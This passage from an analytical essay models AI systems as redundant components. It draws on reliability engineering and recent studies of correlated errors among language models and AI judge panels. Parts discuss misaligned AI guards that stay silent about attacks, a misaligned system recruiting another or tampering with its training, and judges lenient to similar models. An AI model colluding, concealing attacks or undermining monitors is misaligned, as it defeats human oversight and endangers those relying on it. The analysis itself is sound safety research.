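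Another assumption is that the race has one winner and that the prize is decisive. *Against racing to AGI*, which cites Armstrong and colleagues for the claim that racing trades away safety, questions whether the winner could really dominate the losers. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. It then argues that these payoffs are wrong, because racing adds catastrophic risks that the winner shares, and cooperation offers most of the same benefits. If governments accepted this argument, having more developers would put less pressure on p. That depends on what decision-makers believe, but the model takes their preferences as given.

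### Thieves who divide their effort

Having more projects can also lower p. In the earlier theft example, an attacker's chance of success fell from 50% against a single project to 33% against each of three, but it would have had to fall below 21% for three projects to be safer than one.

That break-even point is what we would get if every hour of hacking were an independent try with the same small chance of success. A third of the hours would then give a 20.6% chance against each project, and the chance of breaking into at least one would be exactly 50%, however the attacker divided the time. The commenter's 33% implies that the first hours spent on a project achieve more than later ones, which is plausible if attackers start with the easiest weaknesses. If a break-in instead takes long, concentrated work, splitting the effort would help the defenders.

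The commenter also expected companies to differ in how seriously they take security. If the three projects' chances of being breached are 10%, 33% and 56%, the chance of at least one breach rises from 70% to 73%, as Boland and Proschan's result predicts. An attacker would do better still by looking for the weakest project first.

### Can adding guards make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more guards may produce less security. Extra guards might help an attacker from the inside, slack off because they rely on each other, or lead people to run the plant in riskier ways.

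*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn) suggests other ways a larger force could do harm, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team. Bunn cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that such effects have occurred at American plants. But he points out that these arguments only prove that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't prove that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Sagan acknowledges this.

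The insider problem carries over most directly to AI. A guard has access that an outsider lacks, and an AI guard may itself be misaligned. In the earlier illustration, where each guard had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, two guards were better than three. One advantage of AI guards over armed ones is that a developer can let them read another system's actions and raise an alarm, but do nothing else. A corrupt guard of this kind could still stay silent, but it would have fewer ways to cause harm directly.

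Staff may check alerts less carefully if they assume that several AI systems have already looked, even though an AI guard itself has no obvious reason to get lazy because another is on duty. A developer with a fixed budget may also give each guard less time to examine each case. If one guard misses 30% of attacks, and dividing its budget among five has the same effect as dividing the hacker's hours, the five together still miss 30%. The developer would then have five possible insiders instead of one, with no extra protection.

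Riskier operation seems to be a serious problem for AI because developers decide what to deploy partly based on how strong their safeguards are. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of attempting an attack that would succeed if nobody stopped it, and a guard stops 70% of attempts. The risk falls to 3%. If the developer then gives the system more freedom and the chance of an attempt rises to 33%, the risk returns to about 10%. With two such guards working independently, the risk from one system is at most 9% even if it is certain to attempt an attack, so giving that system more freedom cannot cancel the whole benefit. But deploying more systems can. If twelve systems each have a 10% chance of making an attempt and each has its own two guards, the chance of at least one successful attack is 10.3%, slightly higher than for a single system with no guards.

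## What happens to the formulas when systems fail together?

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI systems fail independently, and dropping that assumption can change the answer greatly. Earlier, the risk for ten systems was 3.3% when the aligned ones missed attacks independently, and 46% when they all had the same blind spots. The k-out-of-n structure stays the same when failures are dependent, and only the probability of each number of failures changes. In the calculations below, a system is again a separately trained model, and all its copies count as one component.

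### Three sources of dependence

Systems may fail together because their failures have a shared cause. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, gives the example of two resistors that can burn out separately but are both destroyed by a surge of current. For AI systems, the shared cause might be a flaw in data that several developers use for training.

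One failure may also cause another. Apostolakis's example is an aircraft engine that explodes and disables the one next to it. A misaligned AI system might similarly persuade a second system to join it, or tamper with the second system's training. Apostolakis counts the exploding engine as a common-cause failure, but failures that spread affect risk differently from failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two AI systems has a 10% chance of failing by itself, and a failure has a 20% chance of spreading to the other system. The chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%. The chance that at least one fails stays at 19%, because nothing can spread until one system has failed. Each system's total failure probability, p, rises from 10% to 11.8%.

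The third source is our own uncertainty, which needs no causal link between the failures. Suppose several developers use the same new training method. Each system has a 1% chance of failing if the method works and a 19% chance if it doesn't. We think the two cases are equally likely, so p is 10% for each system. The chance that two given systems both fail is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 1.81%, compared with 1% if failures were independent. If the first system fails, the method probably doesn't work, and the second system's chance of failing rises to 18.1%. If the first five systems don't fail, the sixth one's chance falls to 5.8%.

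Statisticians call such failures exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a particular set of failures depends on how many systems fail but not on which ones. Independent failures with the same p are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones. If p is unknown, with mean m and variance V, the chance that two given systems both fail is the average of p², which is m² + V. Under independence it would be m², so dependence adds V. Dividing V by m(1 − m) gives the pairwise correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always occur together. For the new training method, V is 0.09², or 0.0081, and ρ is 0.09.

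The training method differs in practice from an ordinary shared cause. It already works or doesn't, and the failures are correlated only for somebody who doesn't know which. Someone who knew that it didn't work would treat the systems as independent, each with a 19% chance of failing. Tests on these systems could therefore show that p is close to 19%, but they would find no correlation between the failures. Only evidence about whether the method works would reduce this kind of dependence, so isolating the systems from each other wouldn't help.

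### One shock that makes every system fail

The simplest model of a shared cause has two steps. With probability c, a shock occurs during the period and every system fails. If there is no shock, each system fails independently with probability q. A given system therefore fails with probability:

p = c + (1 − c)q

Engineers call c/p the beta factor. It is the share of a system's failure probability that comes from the common cause. The formulas for the two extreme structures become:

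P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × q^n

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n

For a threshold structure, the risk is c plus (1 − c) times the binomial risk, with q in place of p.

For five systems with p = 0.1 and a beta factor of 0.1, c is 0.01 and q is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. If all five must fail, the risk rises a thousandfold, from 0.00001 under independence to 0.010. If one failure is enough, the risk falls slightly, from 0.410 to 0.385. The table adds the thresholds in between and two larger beta factors, with p = 0.1 throughout. All the numbers are illustrative.

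| Failures needed (k) | Independent | Beta factor 0.1 | Beta factor 0.5 | Beta factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

Every column again adds up to 0.5, the expected number of failures, however strongly the systems depend on each other, so for a given p, dependence can't raise the risk at every threshold or lower it at every threshold. It concentrates the same expected number of failures in fewer, larger events. This lowers the risk for an any-one structure, where five failures at once do no more damage than one, and raises it for an all-must-fail structure, which fails only when all five systems fail at once. With a beta factor of 1, the five systems always fail together, so the risk is the same for every k.

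The row for two failures shows that a threshold structure's risk can fall as well as rise. It drops a little at first, because systems that fail in a shock fail less often on their own, and then rises to 10%.

Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, simulated three-component systems under three models of dependence and found the same pattern. Dependence made parallel systems less reliable and series systems more reliable, with mixed results for two-out-of-three systems. A common cause that could hit all three components didn't change the two-out-of-three system's median lifetime. This follows from Condorcet's theorem. At a component's median lifetime, its probability of having failed is one half, so the system is equally likely to have failed whether its components fail independently or together. Before that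 time, dependence makes the system more likely to have failed, and afterwards less likely.

### The floor under the risk

In an all-must-fail structure, the term q^n shrinks quickly as systems are added, but c does not change. With p = 0.1 and a beta factor of 0.1, the risk is 1.8% for two systems, 1.07% for three and 1.0% for any larger number. Apostolakis notes that reliability can never exceed the chance of surviving the common cause, however much redundancy is added.

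He uses the limit to explain an earlier calculation by Epler for the redundant channels of a nuclear reactor's protection system. Each channel failed by chance at a rate of 0.1 a year, common-cause failures occurred at a rate of 0.01 a year, and operators tested the channels every tenth of a year. Between tests, the probability that all the channels failed by chance was 10⁻⁴ for two channels, 10⁻⁶ for three and 10⁻⁸ for four. The probability of a common-cause failure was 10⁻³ however many channels there were. With four channels, leaving out common causes would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 100,000, even though the beta factor was only about 9%.

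The floor also changes which improvements are worth making. For the five systems with a beta factor of 0.1, eliminating every independent failure would leave the all-must-fail risk at 1.0%, while halving the shock probability c would halve it. In the any-one case, reducing independent failures matters far more, because removing the shock entirely would lower the risk only from 38.5% to 37.9%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. A failure here means that a system misses a fault. They list what two systems might share, including the model family, the training data used for alignment, the software tools, the guardrails and the hosting. Each shared item i has its own probability c_i of making both systems miss the fault. If these shocks are independent of each other, then:

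c = 1 − (1 − c_1) × (1 − c_2) × …

This is the any-one formula again, since one shared flaw is enough to make the systems fail together. Three shared items with failure probabilities of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% give the c of about 1% used above. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the formula overstates c if two items fail through the same mechanism, and that nobody can yet estimate the separate probabilities. For comparison, they report that the safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics of diverse design.

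Past failures don't help much with estimating c. Apostolakis argues that one can estimate a component's ordinary failure rate from similar components elsewhere, but that a common-cause failure may be new and unique to the system. He therefore expects estimates of the common-cause failure rate to rest mostly on engineering judgement.

A shock may also hit only some of the systems. A complete analysis would give separate rates for shocks that hit each pair, each group of three and so on, which Apostolakis considers impractical. The risk can depend on which groups are exposed. Suppose a shared flaw has a 1% chance of making three of five systems fail together, and the other two fail independently with probability 0.1. The risk of catastrophe is then at least 1% if three failures are enough to cause it, but only about 0.01% if all five systems must fail.

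### Situations that are difficult for everyone

Systems can also fail together without a shock or a shared part, because some situations are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies this in the case where several teams independently write the same program and the finished versions vote.

Imagine all the programmers who might write such a program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p, the average of θ. For a given input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives:

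P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty across inputs is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, even programs written separately will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Knight and Leveson found such an excess in an experiment with 27 programs.

Suppose that in 2% of situations each AI system has a 0.5 chance of failing, and that in the rest no system fails. Each system's overall failure probability, p, is then 0.01. Two systems that face the same situation both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.005, which is fifty times the 0.0001 that independence would give. If one fails, the situation must be one of the 2%, so the other has a 0.5 chance of failing.

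With five systems, the chance that all fail is 0.06%, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ under independence. In this example, each added system halves that chance, so it keeps falling toward zero, but under independence each would cut it by a factor of a hundred. The chance that at least one of the five fails is 1.9%, compared with 4.9% under independence, and adding more systems can never raise it above 2% per situation. Over a hundred unrelated situations, the chance of at least one failure among the five systems still reaches 86%.

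This holds only if the systems face the same situation. If each system's situations are picked separately, the chance that two given systems both fail goes back to 0.0001. Failures are therefore more dependent among five AI advisers assessing the same new model than among five AI systems doing unrelated jobs, even if the developers are equally separate in both groups.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that whether failures are independent, however rare they are, depends on how much difficulty varies, not on its average. In their example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26, not 0.25. The same arithmetic describes the untested training method, except that its "condition" is the same in every situation the systems meet, so a long run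 of varied situations doesn't average it out.

When failures are rare, small variations in failure probability across inputs can have large effects. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no programs fail on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each remaining input. The average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduces it by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five that the formula predicts.

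### Large populations under variable difficulty

The common-shock model is a special case of the difficulty model in which a fraction c of situations have difficulty 1 and the rest have difficulty q. For a given difficulty, the number of failures is binomial, so the earlier formulas still apply to each situation separately. But in a large population, the share of systems that fail approaches the difficulty of the situation, not the average difficulty p.

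For a threshold set as a share of the population, the risk therefore approaches the probability that the difficulty exceeds that share as systems are added. (A difficulty exactly at the threshold adds some risk, as with p = 0.5 and a majority.) In the earlier example, the training method leaves all the systems with a 1% chance of failing or all of them with a 19% chance, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If catastrophe requires 15% of the systems to fail, the risk approaches 50% as systems are added. The independence formula would wrongly give a risk approaching zero, because it uses the average p of 10%, which is below the threshold.

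Eckhardt and Lee found that there can also be a best number of voters when inputs vary in difficulty. By Condorcet's theorem, adding versions helps on inputs with a difficulty below one half and hurts on those above it. In one of their examples, the risk is lowest with seven versions. Adding more increases it, though it stays lower than with a single version. In another example, 60% of versions fail on each of a small set of inputs and none fail elsewhere, so a single version is better than any vote. The average p in that example is far below one half, so Condorcet's condition alone doesn't show that voting helps.

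Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must use different methods. Situations that are hard for method A may then be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty. The chance that one program of each kind fails is the average of θ_A × θ_B, which is:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

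Programs built by different methods can in principle fail together less often than independence predicts, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If method A's programs fail half the time in 2% of situations, and method B's fail half the time in a different 2%, each has a p of 1%, but a program from A never fails together with one from B. The chance that at least one of the two fails rises slightly, from 1.99% under independence to 2%. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* generalises a model that Hughes published in 1987 and reaches the same conclusion about forced diversity for hardware.

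These results concern what is possible. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diverse versions add some reliability, but no agreement on how much, and they consider any particular system hard to evaluate. It is a separate question whether AI developers could deliberately make their systems fail in different situations.

Littlewood and Miller also point out that the roles of programs and inputs can be swapped, so that one randomly chosen program receives two randomly chosen inputs instead of two programs receiving one input. The program fails on both inputs with probability p² plus the variance in failure probability between programs. This variance is why a system's years were not independent in the earlier calculation of repeated exposure.

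### How many independent systems is a correlated group worth?

A common way to summarise dependence is to say that n correlated systems are worth some smaller number of independent ones. The calculation starts from the variance of the number of failures. Each system contributes p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share of systems that fail:

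variance of the share = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With N independent systems, the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. The two are equal when:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, five systems are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, ten to 5.3 and a hundred to 9.2. As n grows, N approaches 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who take the formula from survey sampling, point out that at ρ = 0.5 no number of AI reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

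This effective number is useful for questions about averages. If a hundred systems each fail with probability p = 0.1, we expect ten failures. The standard deviation of the number of failures is 3 if the systems are independent and 9.9 if ρ is 0.1. Counting failures among a hundred systems with that correlation therefore gives an estimate of p about as precise as counting them among nine independent systems.

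Putting the effective number into p^n can give a badly wrong estimate of the risk that every system fails. For the hundred systems, it gives 0.1 to the power of 9.2, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the correlation comes from a common shock, the risk is instead about 1%, more than ten million times higher. Other models with the same p and ρ give a risk far below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The effective number matches the spread of outcomes around the average, but we can infer little from that spread about the far end of the distribution, where every system fails.

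### Why p and ρ do not determine the risk

Two models with the same p and ρ can differ in almost every other respect. In a beta-binomial model, the failure probability varies from situation to situation according to a beta distribution, and the systems fail independently given its value. In a shared-outcome model, there is a probability ρ that all the systems behave identically, in which case they all fail with probability p and all work otherwise; the rest of the time, they fail independently, each with probability p.

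The table compares these models for five systems with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. For the beta-binomial model, that requires a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 8.1. The chance that all five fail is then:

(0.9 × 1.9 × 2.9 × 3.9 × 4.9) / (9 × 10 × 11 × 12 × 13) = 0.0006

In the shared-outcome model it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or 0.010.

| Failures needed (k) | Independent (ρ = 0) | Beta-binomial | Shared outcome |
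|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 0.57% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 1.0% |

Which kind of dependence is worse depends on how many failures it takes and on the size of the population. With five systems, the shared-outcome model has a risk about sixteen times as high as the beta-binomial model if all five must fail, but a lower risk if three failures are enough. With a very large number of systems, the shared-outcome model has the higher risk that most of them fail, at 1% compared with about 0.3% in the beta-binomial model.

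The full range is wider still. If all five systems fail, any given pair of them must fail too, and the chance of that is p² + ρp(1 − p), or 1.9%. The all-must-fail risk therefore can't exceed 1.9%, and some joint distributions reach that limit. A majority failure means three or more systems fail, which makes at least three failing pairs. The expected number of failing pairs is 10 × 0.019, or 0.19, so the probability of a majority failure can't exceed 0.19/3, or about 6.3%. Some distributions reach that limit too. Both risks can also be zero, if no more than two systems ever fail at once.

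Even when ρ = 0, systems can all fail together far more often than independence predicts. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) studies events that are independent in pairs but not necessarily in larger groups. It treats the probability of each number of failures as an unknown and uses linear programming to find the highest possible chance of k or more. For five systems with p = 0.1, the chance that all fail can be as high as 1%, a thousand times the figure under full independence. This happens if all five fail with probability 1%, exactly one fails with probability 45%, and none fail otherwise. Checking every pair of systems would not reveal this risk, because each pair is uncorrelated.

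Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimate of c has the same problem. They took p = 0.1 and a ρ of about 0.44 from a measured panel of AI judges, and derived a floor of 4.6%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that these two numbers are compatible with any floor from zero to 4.6%. In both the common-shock model and a beta-distributed difficulty model, a single reviewer misses 10% of faults and a pair misses 4.94%. The models differ only with three or more reviewers. Three reviewers all miss a fault 4.65% of the time in the first model and 3.20% in the second. For nine reviewers the figures are 4.64% and 0.94%, and only the second model's figure keeps falling towards zero as reviewers are added.

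Data on pairs of systems therefore can't show whether there is a floor. That requires data on how often three or more systems fail together, and Ghanem and Al-Bander add that data on three systems may not be enough to tell a small floor from none. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture failures whose probability varies with the input.

### Testing a published bound

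Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, rely on a correlation coefficient of this kind. Their software splits a business task into small steps, gives each step to several language models, and accepts the answer that most of them return. The aim is at most 3.4 errors per million steps, a standard from manufacturing. Patel and colleagues first assume independent errors and then offer a "correlated error bound" for when that assumption fails:

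risk ≤ (1 − ρ) × (risk if independent) + ρ × p

Their proof assumes the shared-outcome model, in which all the systems share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. The right-hand side is the exact risk under that model, but the proof doesn't cover other models with the same ρ, so the formula is not a bound for correlated errors in general. With five systems and p = ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a 1.8% risk of a wrong majority, compared with 2.9% for the beta-binomial model in the table and a true upper limit of 6.3%.

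Patel and colleagues conclude that their design, with eleven models and a 5% error rate, would still meet the target at a correlation (ρ) of about 0.99. Their own formula contradicts this, because at ρ = 0.99 the second term alone is 0.99 × 0.05, or almost 5%, which is about 15,000 times the target.

The mistake is in the rearrangement. ρ × p must stay below the target, so ρ can't exceed 0.0000034/0.05, or about 0.00007, however many models vote. Even with independent errors, eleven models would have a risk of 5.8 per million, which is above the target of 3.4 per million. The paper itself gives thirteen as the minimum.

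Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. In the shared-outcome model, that implies an error rate of at least 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 per million, however many models are added. But they report 3.4 per million from their evaluation. Both figures could be right if the errors followed some other pattern, for instance if models that failed on the same step gave different wrong answers, so that none of those answers won the vote. The paper assumes that errors are diverse in this way, and it acknowledges that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share.

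## How often do real AI systems fail together?

Most of the examples so far assumed a value for the strength of the dependence between systems. Researchers have measured joint failures among programs that different people wrote to the same specification, and among language models that answered the same questions. Most of these studies found far more joint failures than independence predicts. There is much less data on misaligned acts. Unless otherwise noted, one trained model still counts as one component.

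### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee analysed, separately written versions of a program vote. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. It relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption.

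Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. The test needed that many inputs because good programs rarely fail. Suppose each version failed on 0.05% of inputs. If the failures were independent, two or more versions would fail together on about 87 inputs in a million, so a test with a thousand inputs would probably show no joint failures.

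*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the software versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the original conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". If the versions failed independently, an excess this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

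Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately. The original claim was fairly narrow. It covered only the problem that the programmers had solved, and it concerned whether the programs failed independently, not whether voting helps.

The excess fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Brilliant and colleagues expect that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have reduced the excess much.

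Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code notes that people have started experimenting again with many versions of the same program. If one model writes all the versions, it is in effect a single programmer, so they may share more faults than versions written by 27 people.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the 349 models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for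 random picks.

These figures weaken the defence of voting that Patel and colleagues relied on, which is that models failing on the same step give different wrong answers. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, their answers differed only 40% of the time. That may overstate the problem for open-ended work, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers and one is often more tempting than the rest. The figures also don't show how often two models are wrong together, because they cover only questions that both got wrong.

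Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, a rare measurement of an all-must-fail structure. Each firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms and random rankings, the chance that an applicant gets no interview is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. With the language models, it was around 20%. Shared error doesn't explain all of the gap, because the firms were filling the same job and any competent firm would reject an applicant who didn't fit it.

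Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at the link with accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have. If c is the actual agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, their similarity score is:

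similarity = (c − e) / (1 − e)

For two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions, e is 0.81 for both being right plus 0.0033 for the same wrong answer. If the models actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is 0.46. (The full measure uses the probability that a model gives each option, not just its final choice.)

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The similarity of the models' answers rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

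Joint failures can become rarer even as models' errors become more similar, because better models also fail less often. Suppose the failure probability p falls from 30% to 10% while the correlation ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance that two given models both fail then drops from 15.3% to 5.5%, a factor of about three. If failures were independent, it would drop by a factor of nine.

Similarity also affects how well one AI system can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). An AI guard with the same bias would be most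 lenient towards systems that share its blind spots.

### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges therefore provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number.

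A majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and accuracy improved for six of the nine judges when each was removed on its own.

Kohli also counted how often all nine judges failed together, which is hard to infer from the effective number, as the previous section explained. The next table compares the counts with three calculations. One assumes independence and multiplies the judges' individual error rates. The other two apply the models of dependence compared earlier, using the average error rate of 32.5% and the correlation of 0.391.

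| | All nine right | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's count | 290 | 51 |
| Independent errors | 29 | 0.04 |
| Beta-binomial model | 288 | 47 |
| Shared-outcome model | 282 | 127 |

The independence model fits very badly, since it predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on only one pair in about 25,000. The beta-binomial model, in which difficulty varies from item to item, comes very close to both counts. The shared-outcome model predicts more than twice as many cases with all nine wrong. The judges' errors therefore seem to come more from differences in item difficulty than from all nine sometimes sharing one outcome, though two counts from one dataset can't rule out a small floor.

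Human disagreement only partly explained which items were hard for the judges. Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much people disagreed on them and let each judge's error rate differ between groups. This accounted for just 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli would have expected about 0.02% if the judges were independent. All nine also got another 22 items wrong, but they split between the two wrong answers, so the votes would at least have shown disagreement.

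The result was fairly similar under other conditions. The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 1.99 when the judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt. Rewording the instructions hardly changed it, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Pairs of judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined two different families.

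For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. The comparison favors people because the human majority defines the correct answer. On ambiguous items, a judge that disagrees with most people may not be wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a smaller loss in a panel of ten models with openly available weights, which was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. It also reports that two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so their errors were far from identical, though more correlated than the average of 0.24 between different models.

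### How often is every model wrong?

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers and counts the questions that all of them got wrong. Voting, like any other method that selects one of the models' answers, must fail on these questions.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
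| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |

On the first set of mathematics questions, the best model was wrong 16.4% of the time, and all 67 models were wrong on the same question 5.2% of the time. So when the best model was wrong, there was a 32% chance that the other 66 were wrong too. This estimate is rough because all the models failed together on only 17 questions, and the 95% interval for the 5.2% rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

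Chen then tested whether correlations between pairs of models could have predicted this rate. In the calculation, each model has a hidden score on each question, part shared by all the models and part its own, and its answer is wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. With the measured correlation between pairs, the calculation predicts that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of questions. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The calculation was accurate for pairs, but it increasingly underestimated how often all the models failed together as the pool grew.

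This is a practical example of the earlier point that p and ρ don't determine the chance that everything fails. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that makes the whole pool fail on certain questions. One such cause could be an error in the answer key, which would lead to every correct answer to that question being marked wrong. A few such errors among 330 questions would noticeably change a count of 17.

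An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly put the excess at 32 times instead of 2.5. The calculation needs the correlation (0.78) between the models' hidden scores, but the earlier version used the correlation (0.53) between their results, each marked right or wrong. Studies report both as "error correlation". The formulas in the previous section use the correlation between results.

The zero for graduate science is mostly due to the multiple-choice format. With 52 models and a few options per question, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer, if only by guessing. Chen gave the models 79 of the same questions again without the options, and on ten of them (12.7%) every model was wrong. AI judges marked these answers, so errors shared by the judges might have affected the figure. The change is still far too large to ignore, and it suggests that multiple-choice tests could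 make joint failure look negligible when it isn't.

### Three models reading chemical-hazard pages

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three models on a job where mistakes could hurt someone. The models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for each substance. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right statements. Each model read the pages for each of nine substances ten times.

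No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, in 30 of 70. A majority vote among the three failed in 1 of 70. Voting therefore failed much less often than picking a model at random, which would have failed about 18% of the time, but someone who already knew which model was best would have gained nothing from adding the others.

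If the failures had been independent, Gemini and Qwen would have failed together in about three runs (70 × 7/69 × 30/70), but they never did. This looks like evidence against correlated failures, contrary to what the larger studies found.

The evidence is weak, as Tunctürk and colleagues say, because the runs were not independent trials. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, each of which it got wrong all ten times. The comparison therefore depends on whether Gemini's one difficult substance was among Qwen's three. It was not, but the chance of no overlap would be four in seven even if the difficult substances were unrelated. Repeating each page ten times showed how consistent the models were, but added almost no evidence about whether they fail together.

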